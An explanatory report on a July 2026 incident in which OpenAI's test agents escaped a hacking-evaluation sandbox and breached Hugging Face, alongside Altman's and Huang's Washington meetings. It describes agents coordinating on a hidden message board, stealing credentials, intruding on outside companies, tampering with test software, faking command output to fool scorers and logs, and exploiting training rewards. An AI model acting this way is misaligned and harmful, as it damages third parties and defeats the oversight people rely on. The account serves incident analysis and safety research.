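# Sam Altman's and Jensen Huang's Washington meetings after OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, July 2026

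## Who met whom in Washington, and when?

In the last week of July 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, each went to Washington to see members of Congress and the Trump administration. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Both men had appointments with Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. Altman also went to the White House, two days before a deadline for federal agencies to design a voluntary process for testing the most capable AI models before release.

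Altman and Huang came to Washington separately to discuss different subjects. Altman wanted to talk about OpenAI's next models and how the government would test them. Huang wanted to prevent restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Much of the press coverage combined the two visits. Reuters reported both men's meetings with Senator Warner in one story and placed them after the breach, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* treated the escape as the reason for both invitations.

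The idea that the breach prompted these meetings fits Altman in part and Huang hardly at all. Bloomberg reported on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, that Altman would brief officials and lawmakers the following week, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Brief White House on OpenAI Models' Impact on Work*. OpenAI knew about the breach by then, but the trip was not a response to the uproar that followed. A spokesperson told CNBC that Huang was in Washington to discuss open-weight models and American leadership in AI, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang are heading to Capitol Hill* (Tolomia, 2026).

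### The two executives and the senator

Altman, a co-founder of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, had already dealt with the officials he was going to see. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the June order), which started the testing process. Altman and his staff had spent several weeks talking with officials as the policy took shape, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Yahoo News. After Trump signed the order, Altman wrote on X that it "gets the balance right".

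Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it since. Nvidia is the dominant supplier of chips for training and running AI models, so its customers include both OpenAI and companies that give their models away. According to The Next Web, Nvidia's usual business in Washington is export policy, which determines who may buy its best processors.

Warner is the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and its most senior Democrat. Under the 1976 resolution that created the committee, the majority party chooses the chairman and the minority party chooses the vice chairman, who presides when the chairman is away. In July 2026 Republicans had the majority and Tom Cotton of Arkansas was chairman.

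A vice chairman in the minority sees classified material and is one of the eight members of Congress whom the president must inform of covert operations even when the others are not told. He can question witnesses, write to agencies, propose bills and amendments, and invite anyone to meet him. He cannot schedule a committee hearing or bring a bill to a vote on his own authority, and he can compel a witness to appear only if the committee, where the majority party can outvote his, authorises a subpoena.

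Altman and Huang therefore came to Warner voluntarily. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had invited Huang to testify in public, but he declined, according to Wallstreetcn's *A Major Push! From Silicon Valley to Washington* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

Warner's committee also mattered because it oversees the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency. The June order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which AI models are capable enough at hacking to fall under the new process.

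### Agents, sandboxes, safeguards and open weights

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or browser. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent runs a command, reads the result and decides on the next command, repeating this for hours if necessary. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the log of the intrusion into the company held more than 17,000 events.

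"Frontier model" is a loose term for one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the models it covers change as the technology does. The June order uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order left the agencies to set that threshold, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the missing definition among the points Congress might look into.

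Developers test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems, so that nothing the model does can harm anyone outside. OpenAI's agents got out of one. (Hugging Face also wrote of "short-lived sandboxes" in its account of the attack. Those were temporary environments from which the intruding agents worked, and have nothing to do with OpenAI's containment.)

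Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with dangerous work. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, and may add filters that block suspicious ones before the model answers. Safeguards get in the way of a hacking test, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack anything. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran the models in this case "under reduced safeguards".

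Safeguards can also block legitimate security work. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, they had to submit large volumes of real attack commands. The providers' filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so they blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its servers and customers send in requests, so the developer can add a filter or cut off a user at any time. Once a developer releases the weights, it cannot recall the copies or stop someone from removing the safeguards. Users do not need anyone's permission to keep running the model, and they do not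 have to send private data to another company.

Newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", as the Washington Examiner did in its report on Huang's visit, *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). In stricter usage, an open-source model comes with more than its weights, such as its training code. The most discussed model that week was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights became available for download on Monday, July 27, the day before Huang arrived.

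### The offices that handle AI

No single official ran AI policy in the summer of 2026. David Sacks, a chief architect of the administration's AI agenda, had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 18, 2026). Their influence was passing to a wider group.

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, spread the work further by making the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) responsible for the testing process. The three departments must consult the White House chief of staff, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

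Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, is a political strategist who had little day-to-day involvement with AI. She became somewhat more involved when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, might do to the financial sector. Wiles took the concern seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, Axios reported. Under the June order, the departments consult her through the National Cyber Director.

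As National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross coordinated the government's cybersecurity policy from within the White House, and the NSA's director had to consult him before declaring a model covered. In June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokesperson told Axios that the two were working closely together.

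Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He too is consulted on the choice of covered models. Quartz named him, Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross as the four officials who drove the June order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was not on that list, but he had more direct ways to act on AI companies. His department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff were holding technical meetings in Washington in June. It also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Commerce also controls exports, and in June Lutnick used that power against Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. He is the only administration official who appears in accounts of both Altman's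 and Huang's visits.

Bessent's role was less clear. Axios wrote in June that he "does not directly oversee AI testing", but the order names his department first among those that must design the testing process.

### The calendar

| Date (2026) | Event | What was public beforehand | What came out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Nothing | The company's own statement |
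| Tuesday, July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | Hugging Face's statement, which named no culprit | The company's own statement |
| Monday, July 27 | Warner's office confirmed meetings with Altman and Huang | Altman's trip, but not the Warner meeting | No agenda |
| Tuesday, July 28 | Huang met Warner, Senator Adam Schiff and Lutnick | The Warner meeting | Reports of all three meetings |
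| Wednesday, July 29 | Altman held his Senate meetings | The Warner meeting, and a general plan to see lawmakers | Reports of meetings with lawmakers |
| Thursday, July 30 | Altman went to the White House | The plan to meet officials on Wednesday and Thursday | OpenAI confirmed the visit |
| Saturday, August 1 | Deadline under the June order | The date, since June 2 | On August 3 an official said the tests were final |
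| Tuesday, August 4 | Officials met AI companies about the tests | The invitations | Reports the same day |

Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion in the week of July 16, after the agents had moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. In a statement, they described an autonomous AI attacker but could not identify the model behind it. Five days later, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible, and Altman posted about "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By July 23, the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the matter, according to an official cited in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

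On July 25 Axios reported that Altman would brief the administration on OpenAI's most powerful model and push for its quick approval. The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026) repeated this account the next day. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the senator's two meetings on July 27 but would not say what they were about. Politico reported that Altman also expected to see Bessent and Lutnick. On July 28 Semafor, citing a person familiar with the plans, reported that the administration meetings would be on Wednesday and Thursday.

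Huang had begun campaigning publicly for open models before he reached Washington. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) described a letter in favour of them that he had signed with Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and others. His day in Washington is better documented than Altman's visit, because Bloomberg named the people he met and both he and Warner spoke about open-weight models afterwards.

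Altman's meetings are less fully documented. He spoke to reporters on July 29 after seeing lawmakers, and Bloomberg, Politico and CNBC each reported some of his remarks. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* summarized these reports but did not name the lawmakers, so it does not show whether he met Senator Warner, who had confirmed their meeting in advance. The evidence for the meeting with Wiles also predates it, as Altman told reporters the same day that he would see her that week. PYMNTS's *OpenAI, Trump Administration Discuss Voluntary AI Safety Testing* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on July 30 that Altman had met Bessent and Lutnick. OpenAI later confirmed that he had been at the White House to discuss the voluntary tests and the company's upcoming products.

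The August 1 deadline fell sixty days after the signing of the June order. It was a Saturday, and the administration announced nothing until Monday, when a White House official said the details of the tests were final and that talks with the industry would follow. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* listed Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies invited for Tuesday, August 4. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), published after that meeting, named Microsoft as another participant.

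Also that Tuesday, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how it judged the national security risk of a new model. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner announced the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

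## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face?

From July 11 to July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the live servers behind its service. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They had reached the internet from their sandbox on July 8, and they went to Hugging Face for information that might help them pass the test.

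OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face's own systems on July 11, though agents had misused the accounts of Hugging Face users in May. Some reports date the breach to June, confusing it with a related compromise inside OpenAI. That compromise began on June 26, when agents taking the same test seized control of a piece of software in the company's research network.

### The test and the two models

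The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must turn a security weakness in a piece of software into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a string of characters it should be able to get only by breaking in. When *ExploitGym* (2026) came out in May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed best, solving 157 tasks within a two-hour limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

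The test's creators had warned that some of its tasks might have no solution, and OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks in the company's own trials. These 198 tasks were overrepresented in the breach. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI uses ExploitGym to find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability and decide which safeguards the model needs. For the test, it left out the standing instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds, the second model that reviews risky actions, and its usual filters. After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with the standard ChatGPT set-up and found that this could reduce the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. The result is good news for customers but helps less with the next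 hacking test, which will again need reduced safeguards.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach accepted that a serious test may require such changes, but argued that they make testers more reliant on the controls around the model, such as network limits and a rule for stopping the run. Those controls failed in this incident.

Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with full safeguards. The other, an unnamed research prototype of similar size, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the prototype to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. A small number of OpenAI staff used it for internal research, and the company later deactivated it.

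Three researchers from the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them data but did not pay for the inquiry. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents repeated one of the research prototype's break-ins on a different Hugging Face server and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

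### July 8 to July 13

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym the next day, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in internal software they could reach from inside.

Each agent was supposed to work alone. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it, and this grew into a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

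On July 9 an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions broke into an application that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, was running for a related hacking test. It found nothing useful, but the agents kept the application as a base for later attacks. On July 10 another agent came across 14 working Hugging Face user credentials, which anyone could have found online, and shared them on the board.

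Early on July 11, agents extracted internal credentials from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon they ran their own commands on one of the servers, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join. In under 13 hours they expanded their access from a single server worker to administrator level across several of the company's clusters (groups of machines that work as one system). Sources told Bloomberg that a human hacker would have needed weeks to do what the models did in hours, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*.

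Over the next two days, the agents copied private data and source code. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change into the main version, but the change never reached any software Hugging Face released. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13.

### The extent of the damage

In a fuller reconstruction on July 27, Hugging Face raised its count of recorded events from more than 17,000 to about 17,600. The events spanned four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. The count includes only the actions that investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher.

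The agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the staff messaging platform.

Dubach drew further details from Hugging Face's reports. The company identified five customer datasets that the agents reached, whose names and files all suggested a connection to hacking tests. Its controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one entry containing 136 keys.

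Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models on its site or with any software it shipped to users. The agents may still have had the chance, because they had permission to write to some of the company's repositories, as Dubach pointed out.

The agents also affected other companies. In a statement to Reuters, which the programmer Willison (2026) posted on his blog, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a Modal customer had left its application open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform. Hugging Face later clarified that ExploitGym's creators had nothing to do with the application.

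From July 9 to July 13, the agents also used someone's account at a second company, which OpenAI has not named, to store stolen credentials and attack files. On July 28, OpenAI said the breach involved four accounts on four outside services. The agents only read data in two of them.

### Why they went to Hugging Face

OpenAI first said, on July 21, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face hosts datasets for many AI tests, so it was a sensible place to look. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents no longer needed the answers by the time of the attack, which complicates OpenAI's explanation.

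Within four hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without solving it. They held back because they concluded from the test's published description that the automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked.

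This was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing resources that the group could share.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found the flag, so many of them could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed. OpenAI wrote that the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

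The evidence for these motives is unusually direct because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But the three researchers spent only a combined six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had disclosed any cuts important to their conclusions. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour.

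OpenAI traced part of the cause to training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. Some of the research prototype's training tasks did not work as intended, and it received rewards for getting round them. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned full credit. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run, as did serious cases of agents sharing information without permission.

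A model with this history was then given nearly 200 tasks that may have been impossible. It could use a very large amount of computation and got no reward for giving up. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board.

### Warnings in May, June and early July

The agents had done much of this before. On May 8, during a training run unrelated to ExploitGym, an agent that could not open the files it needed tried to reach the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. That note became the first post on an earlier message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

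On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity knocked out the service late on July 4. Staff investigated on July 5 and discovered the takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used to gain control. A rebuilt version came online early on July 6, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

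Sabin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident and decided to restart the tests did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. At least two groups of its staff had already come across the board, one in late May and the other on June 27.

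OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its August 26 blog post than in the technical report it published the same day. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should" have.

In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an outside researcher in Germany, found another early sign. OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and used them to probe the company's servers as early as May 13, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. OpenAI had disclosed that an agent used a stolen credential that day to look for a biology file, but the researchers who reviewed the new evidence said the probing appeared to go further. Wiedermann-Moeller thought catching it in May could have prevented the July breach. Sydney Von Arx of the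 Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called it a "clear warning sign".

Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the May probing was part of the July attack or gave the agents access to Hugging Face's systems. The events of June 27 and July 5 are therefore the more serious failures. They involved the same test and the research prototype itself, and responders had the evidence available. The May events may still have contributed indirectly. The research prototype was in training while the first message board was active, and OpenAI thinks rewards for this sort of improvised cooperation probably made the prototype think of it more readily in July.

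The METR and Redwood researchers did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, which was outside the agreed scope of their work. Most of what is known about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

### Who noticed the breach, and when

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, after reporting it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

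At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, where agents were again breaking into internal systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI's responders had nothing pointing to Hugging Face until July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. They contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attacker, and disclosed this on July 21.

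In that first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Three days later, Reuters cited people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing until after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. Reuters also found that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed, according to *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026).

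OpenAI's own chronology, published a month later, supports Reuters' sources. The attack its staff discovered internally on July 19 was on OpenAI. Hugging Face had found the attack on its own servers first, had stopped it six days earlier and had already told the authorities and the public. The July 21 statement was not false, because it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI had caught its agents during the attack. The delay was also longer than "a week", since eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the alert.

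OpenAI might have shortened the delay by using its automated monitors. They were already reading the written reasoning of many of its models in training, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. It estimated that the version it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because by August the company knew what to look for. Leaving them off was a separate choice from reducing the safeguards, since a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning does not stop the model from showing how well it can hack.

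### Were the agents "rogue"?

Reuters called the agents rogue, as did Bubna and much of the press. In its first statement, OpenAI described the models more mildly, as "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym and going to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". On that view, the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked, but by terrible means.

Others also described the breach in milder terms. Willison called it an "accidental cyberattack". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Dubach objected to the word "rogue" because people had chosen the goal, tools, computing power and permissions, and because a long series of actions does not prove a hostile purpose.

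Transcripts released in August show that many agents described the attack in their own reasoning as out of scope or unethical and joined it anyway, contradicting Fortune's July report that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, called this "arguably unauthorized" and continued. A second paused over the same problem until another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although no human had given any.

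The agents' goal also broadened. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gained access and collected credentials for the group. Others deliberately risked failing their tasks so the rest could learn how the scorer behaved.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that read about the attack on the message board and called it "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never found the board, so this figure does not show how a typical agent would behave.

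The agents showed little sign of hostility toward people. They tried to disguise their cheating and falsify records of their actions, but nearly always to fool the automated scorer. The investigators rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive humans.

It is fair to call the agents "rogue" in the sense that they acted outside anything OpenAI had authorised, often after recognising this in their reasoning, but the word is misleading if it suggests malice or a plan unrelated to the test. OpenAI described the incident in stronger terms as the summer went on, and by late August it was calling the behaviour misaligned and the breach a "warning shot" about losing control of AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence and added that the breach might be the last such warning.

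## What did OpenAI disclose, and what happened to the model?

OpenAI described the breach in a statement on July 21, updates on July 28 and 29, a conference talk on August 5 and a technical report on August 26. Within a week of the first statement, it had stopped running the research prototype and encrypted its weights, though it has not reported deleting them. The prototype was almost certainly not the model that Altman went to Washington to preview. Some journalists wrote that it was, an easy mistake to make from OpenAI's first description of the prototype.

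### The statements in July

On July 21, OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It said the models had got out through an unknown flaw in third-party software. It did not name the software or mention any victim besides Hugging Face.

OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which lets security teams use its models for defensive work. This access would have been useful to Hugging Face's staff a week earlier, when the filters on commercial models blocked their investigation. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a comment included in OpenAI's statement, and added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

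A week later, OpenAI still had not addressed many questions about the breach, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. In its July 28 update, OpenAI identified the flawed software as Artifactory, a store of software packages that its agents could install without going online themselves. It also acknowledged "a few" outside accounts used in other tests, in addition to the four that the agents had used in the breach. OpenAI did not name the four services, but a source told Reuters that one was Modal, according to Quartz (2026).

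OpenAI also wrote that its "review to date" had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach, but that review was far from finished. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June.

On July 29 OpenAI named its outside reviewers. It had retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and CrowdStrike was checking the company's understanding of what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. The Decoder reported that METR had been urging AI companies to allow independent investigations into the causes of such incidents.

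### The August reports

None of the July statements mentioned that the agents had communicated with one another, so a reader could have pictured one or two models working alone on a test. OpenAI first disclosed the message board on August 5 at the Black Hat security conference, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Its staff also traced the activity back to May and described how agents had kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

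OpenAI's technical report of August 26 put the start earlier still, at April 20, when agents first wrote a file of their own to Artifactory. That was almost twelve weeks before they entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also disclosed warnings that its staff had missed and training rewards that had encouraged cheating. It reported for the first time that agents had tried to tamper with its testing system. From July 9, they replaced a trusted piece of test software in Artifactory's store with a version they controlled, so that later tests might load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

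OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and it did not respond when Forlini asked about this. She also noted that its 37-page report contained no code and none of the messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat, whereas Hugging Face had published both code and evidence from its systems.

Other documents from the same day fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's blog post quoted a number of the agents' messages and some of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues, the METR and Redwood researchers, described the prompt in general terms, but its exact wording remains unpublished. It told each agent to attack its target through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore acted against an explicit instruction, although that instruction did not mention outside companies.

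OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing, separately, how its staff respond when models misbehave in training and testing. In that review, OpenAI would have to explain why people who saw the message board in May and June did not stop it.

The 91-page METR and Redwood assessment, also published on August 26, concluded that agents meant to work in isolation had organised themselves on a large scale, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to work out how to fool the scorer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported the researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

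OpenAI wrote in its August report that the agents' attempts to falsify records of their actions never affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the other August report, in which Wijk and colleagues identified at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, where agents had faked the output of their own commands. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small trials of the technique, and OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. The difference matters because OpenAI's plan for preventing another breach relies heavily on monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions.

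The researchers acknowledged limits to their assessment. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and added one of their seven questions, which asked whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They also wrote that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

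The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They noticed that it often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made their picture of the agents too charitable. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

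### How OpenAI shut down the prototype

OpenAI's first steps dealt with the test rather than the model. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, then on July 20 blocked anyone from starting new ones. It also cut its research agents off from Artifactory.

By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype and its family of related research models, and had locked the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to get output) for the prototype and models built from it. OpenAI has not explained why there was still training or inference to stop after the earlier shutdown.

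OpenAI told the public on July 28 that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. The next day its staff found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from some point in its training) from the same family. OpenAI described this one as "low-traffic", so it was apparently still in occasional use. The July 28 statement may have been correct about the prototype, but OpenAI did not yet have a complete list of the models it was trying to switch off.

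OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. It also started "rekeying" the checkpoints, which means encrypting them again with new keys so the old ones no longer work.

"Deactivated" means that no computer is running the model. "Encrypted" means that the files holding its weights are unreadable without a key, and "restricted" means that few people have permission to access them. None of these steps destroys the model, so someone with the files, the key and enough computing power could run it again.

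The agents had gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research network, where researchers keep models. If an intruder, whether a person or an agent, copied an encrypted file, they would still need the key to read it.

Keeping the weights preserves evidence, but outsiders have not been able to use it. Wijk and colleagues could not ask the prototype questions, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Wijk's team had to infer from transcripts why the prototype acted as it did, and could not run new experiments to test how it would behave in other situations.

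The shutdown may also not have removed all of the prototype's influence. Companies sometimes use one model to generate training data for another, and the researchers had no mandate to check whether OpenAI had trained any of its products on data from the prototype. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI set terms for using related models again. It approves each use separately, and the model must run in a restricted environment, with monitoring, review, and limits on its network access and prompts. As of the August report, ExploitGym was still disabled inside the company, and even lower-risk hacking tests needed separate approval.

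Some of the new rules also apply to models outside the prototype's family. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. In July, staff took hours to begin stopping the runs. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

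This kind of monitoring depends on a model's plans appearing in its written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported in September that when OpenAI tested Astra, its next major model, the written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The monitoring may therefore work less well on the models where it matters most.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted two weeks for Astra, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. "I think it is a good time to slow down," Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks that the newsletter thezvi reproduced.

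### Was this the model Altman came to preview?

On July 26 The Next Web described the model that Altman would present to officials as the one that had hacked Hugging Face. According to the article, the model had also disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture and had escaped its sandbox so often during internal use that OpenAI had to pause it. On July 28 Axios also treated the previewed model as the one that had hacked Hugging Face.

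The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's phrase "pre-release model" suggests a product awaiting launch. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) had repeated the phrase on the day of the first statement. Altman was also about to show officials an unreleased model, and OpenAI had not yet said that it was training several, some only for research.

OpenAI contradicted these reports on July 28. It wrote that the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

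OpenAI had a clear interest in saying so, since Altman was in Washington that week to seek quick approval for its next model. No outsider has confirmed the claim, and Wijk and colleagues attributed it to OpenAI when they repeated it. But the prototype was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol and had few users, which fit the claim. The prototype is also unlikely to have produced the geometry proof, because OpenAI published that result in May and began the reinforcement learning for the prototype and several other research models only in May and June. The Next Web seems to have treated at least two models as one.

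In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on a different internal model, one "from the same family as our next model, Astra", had regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on July 19. These agents found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. Artifactory uses this key to mark access passes as genuine, so the agents could make themselves a new administrator's pass whenever they needed one.

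They then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and created entry points that may have exposed part of its research network to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was among the first to report the link to Astra.

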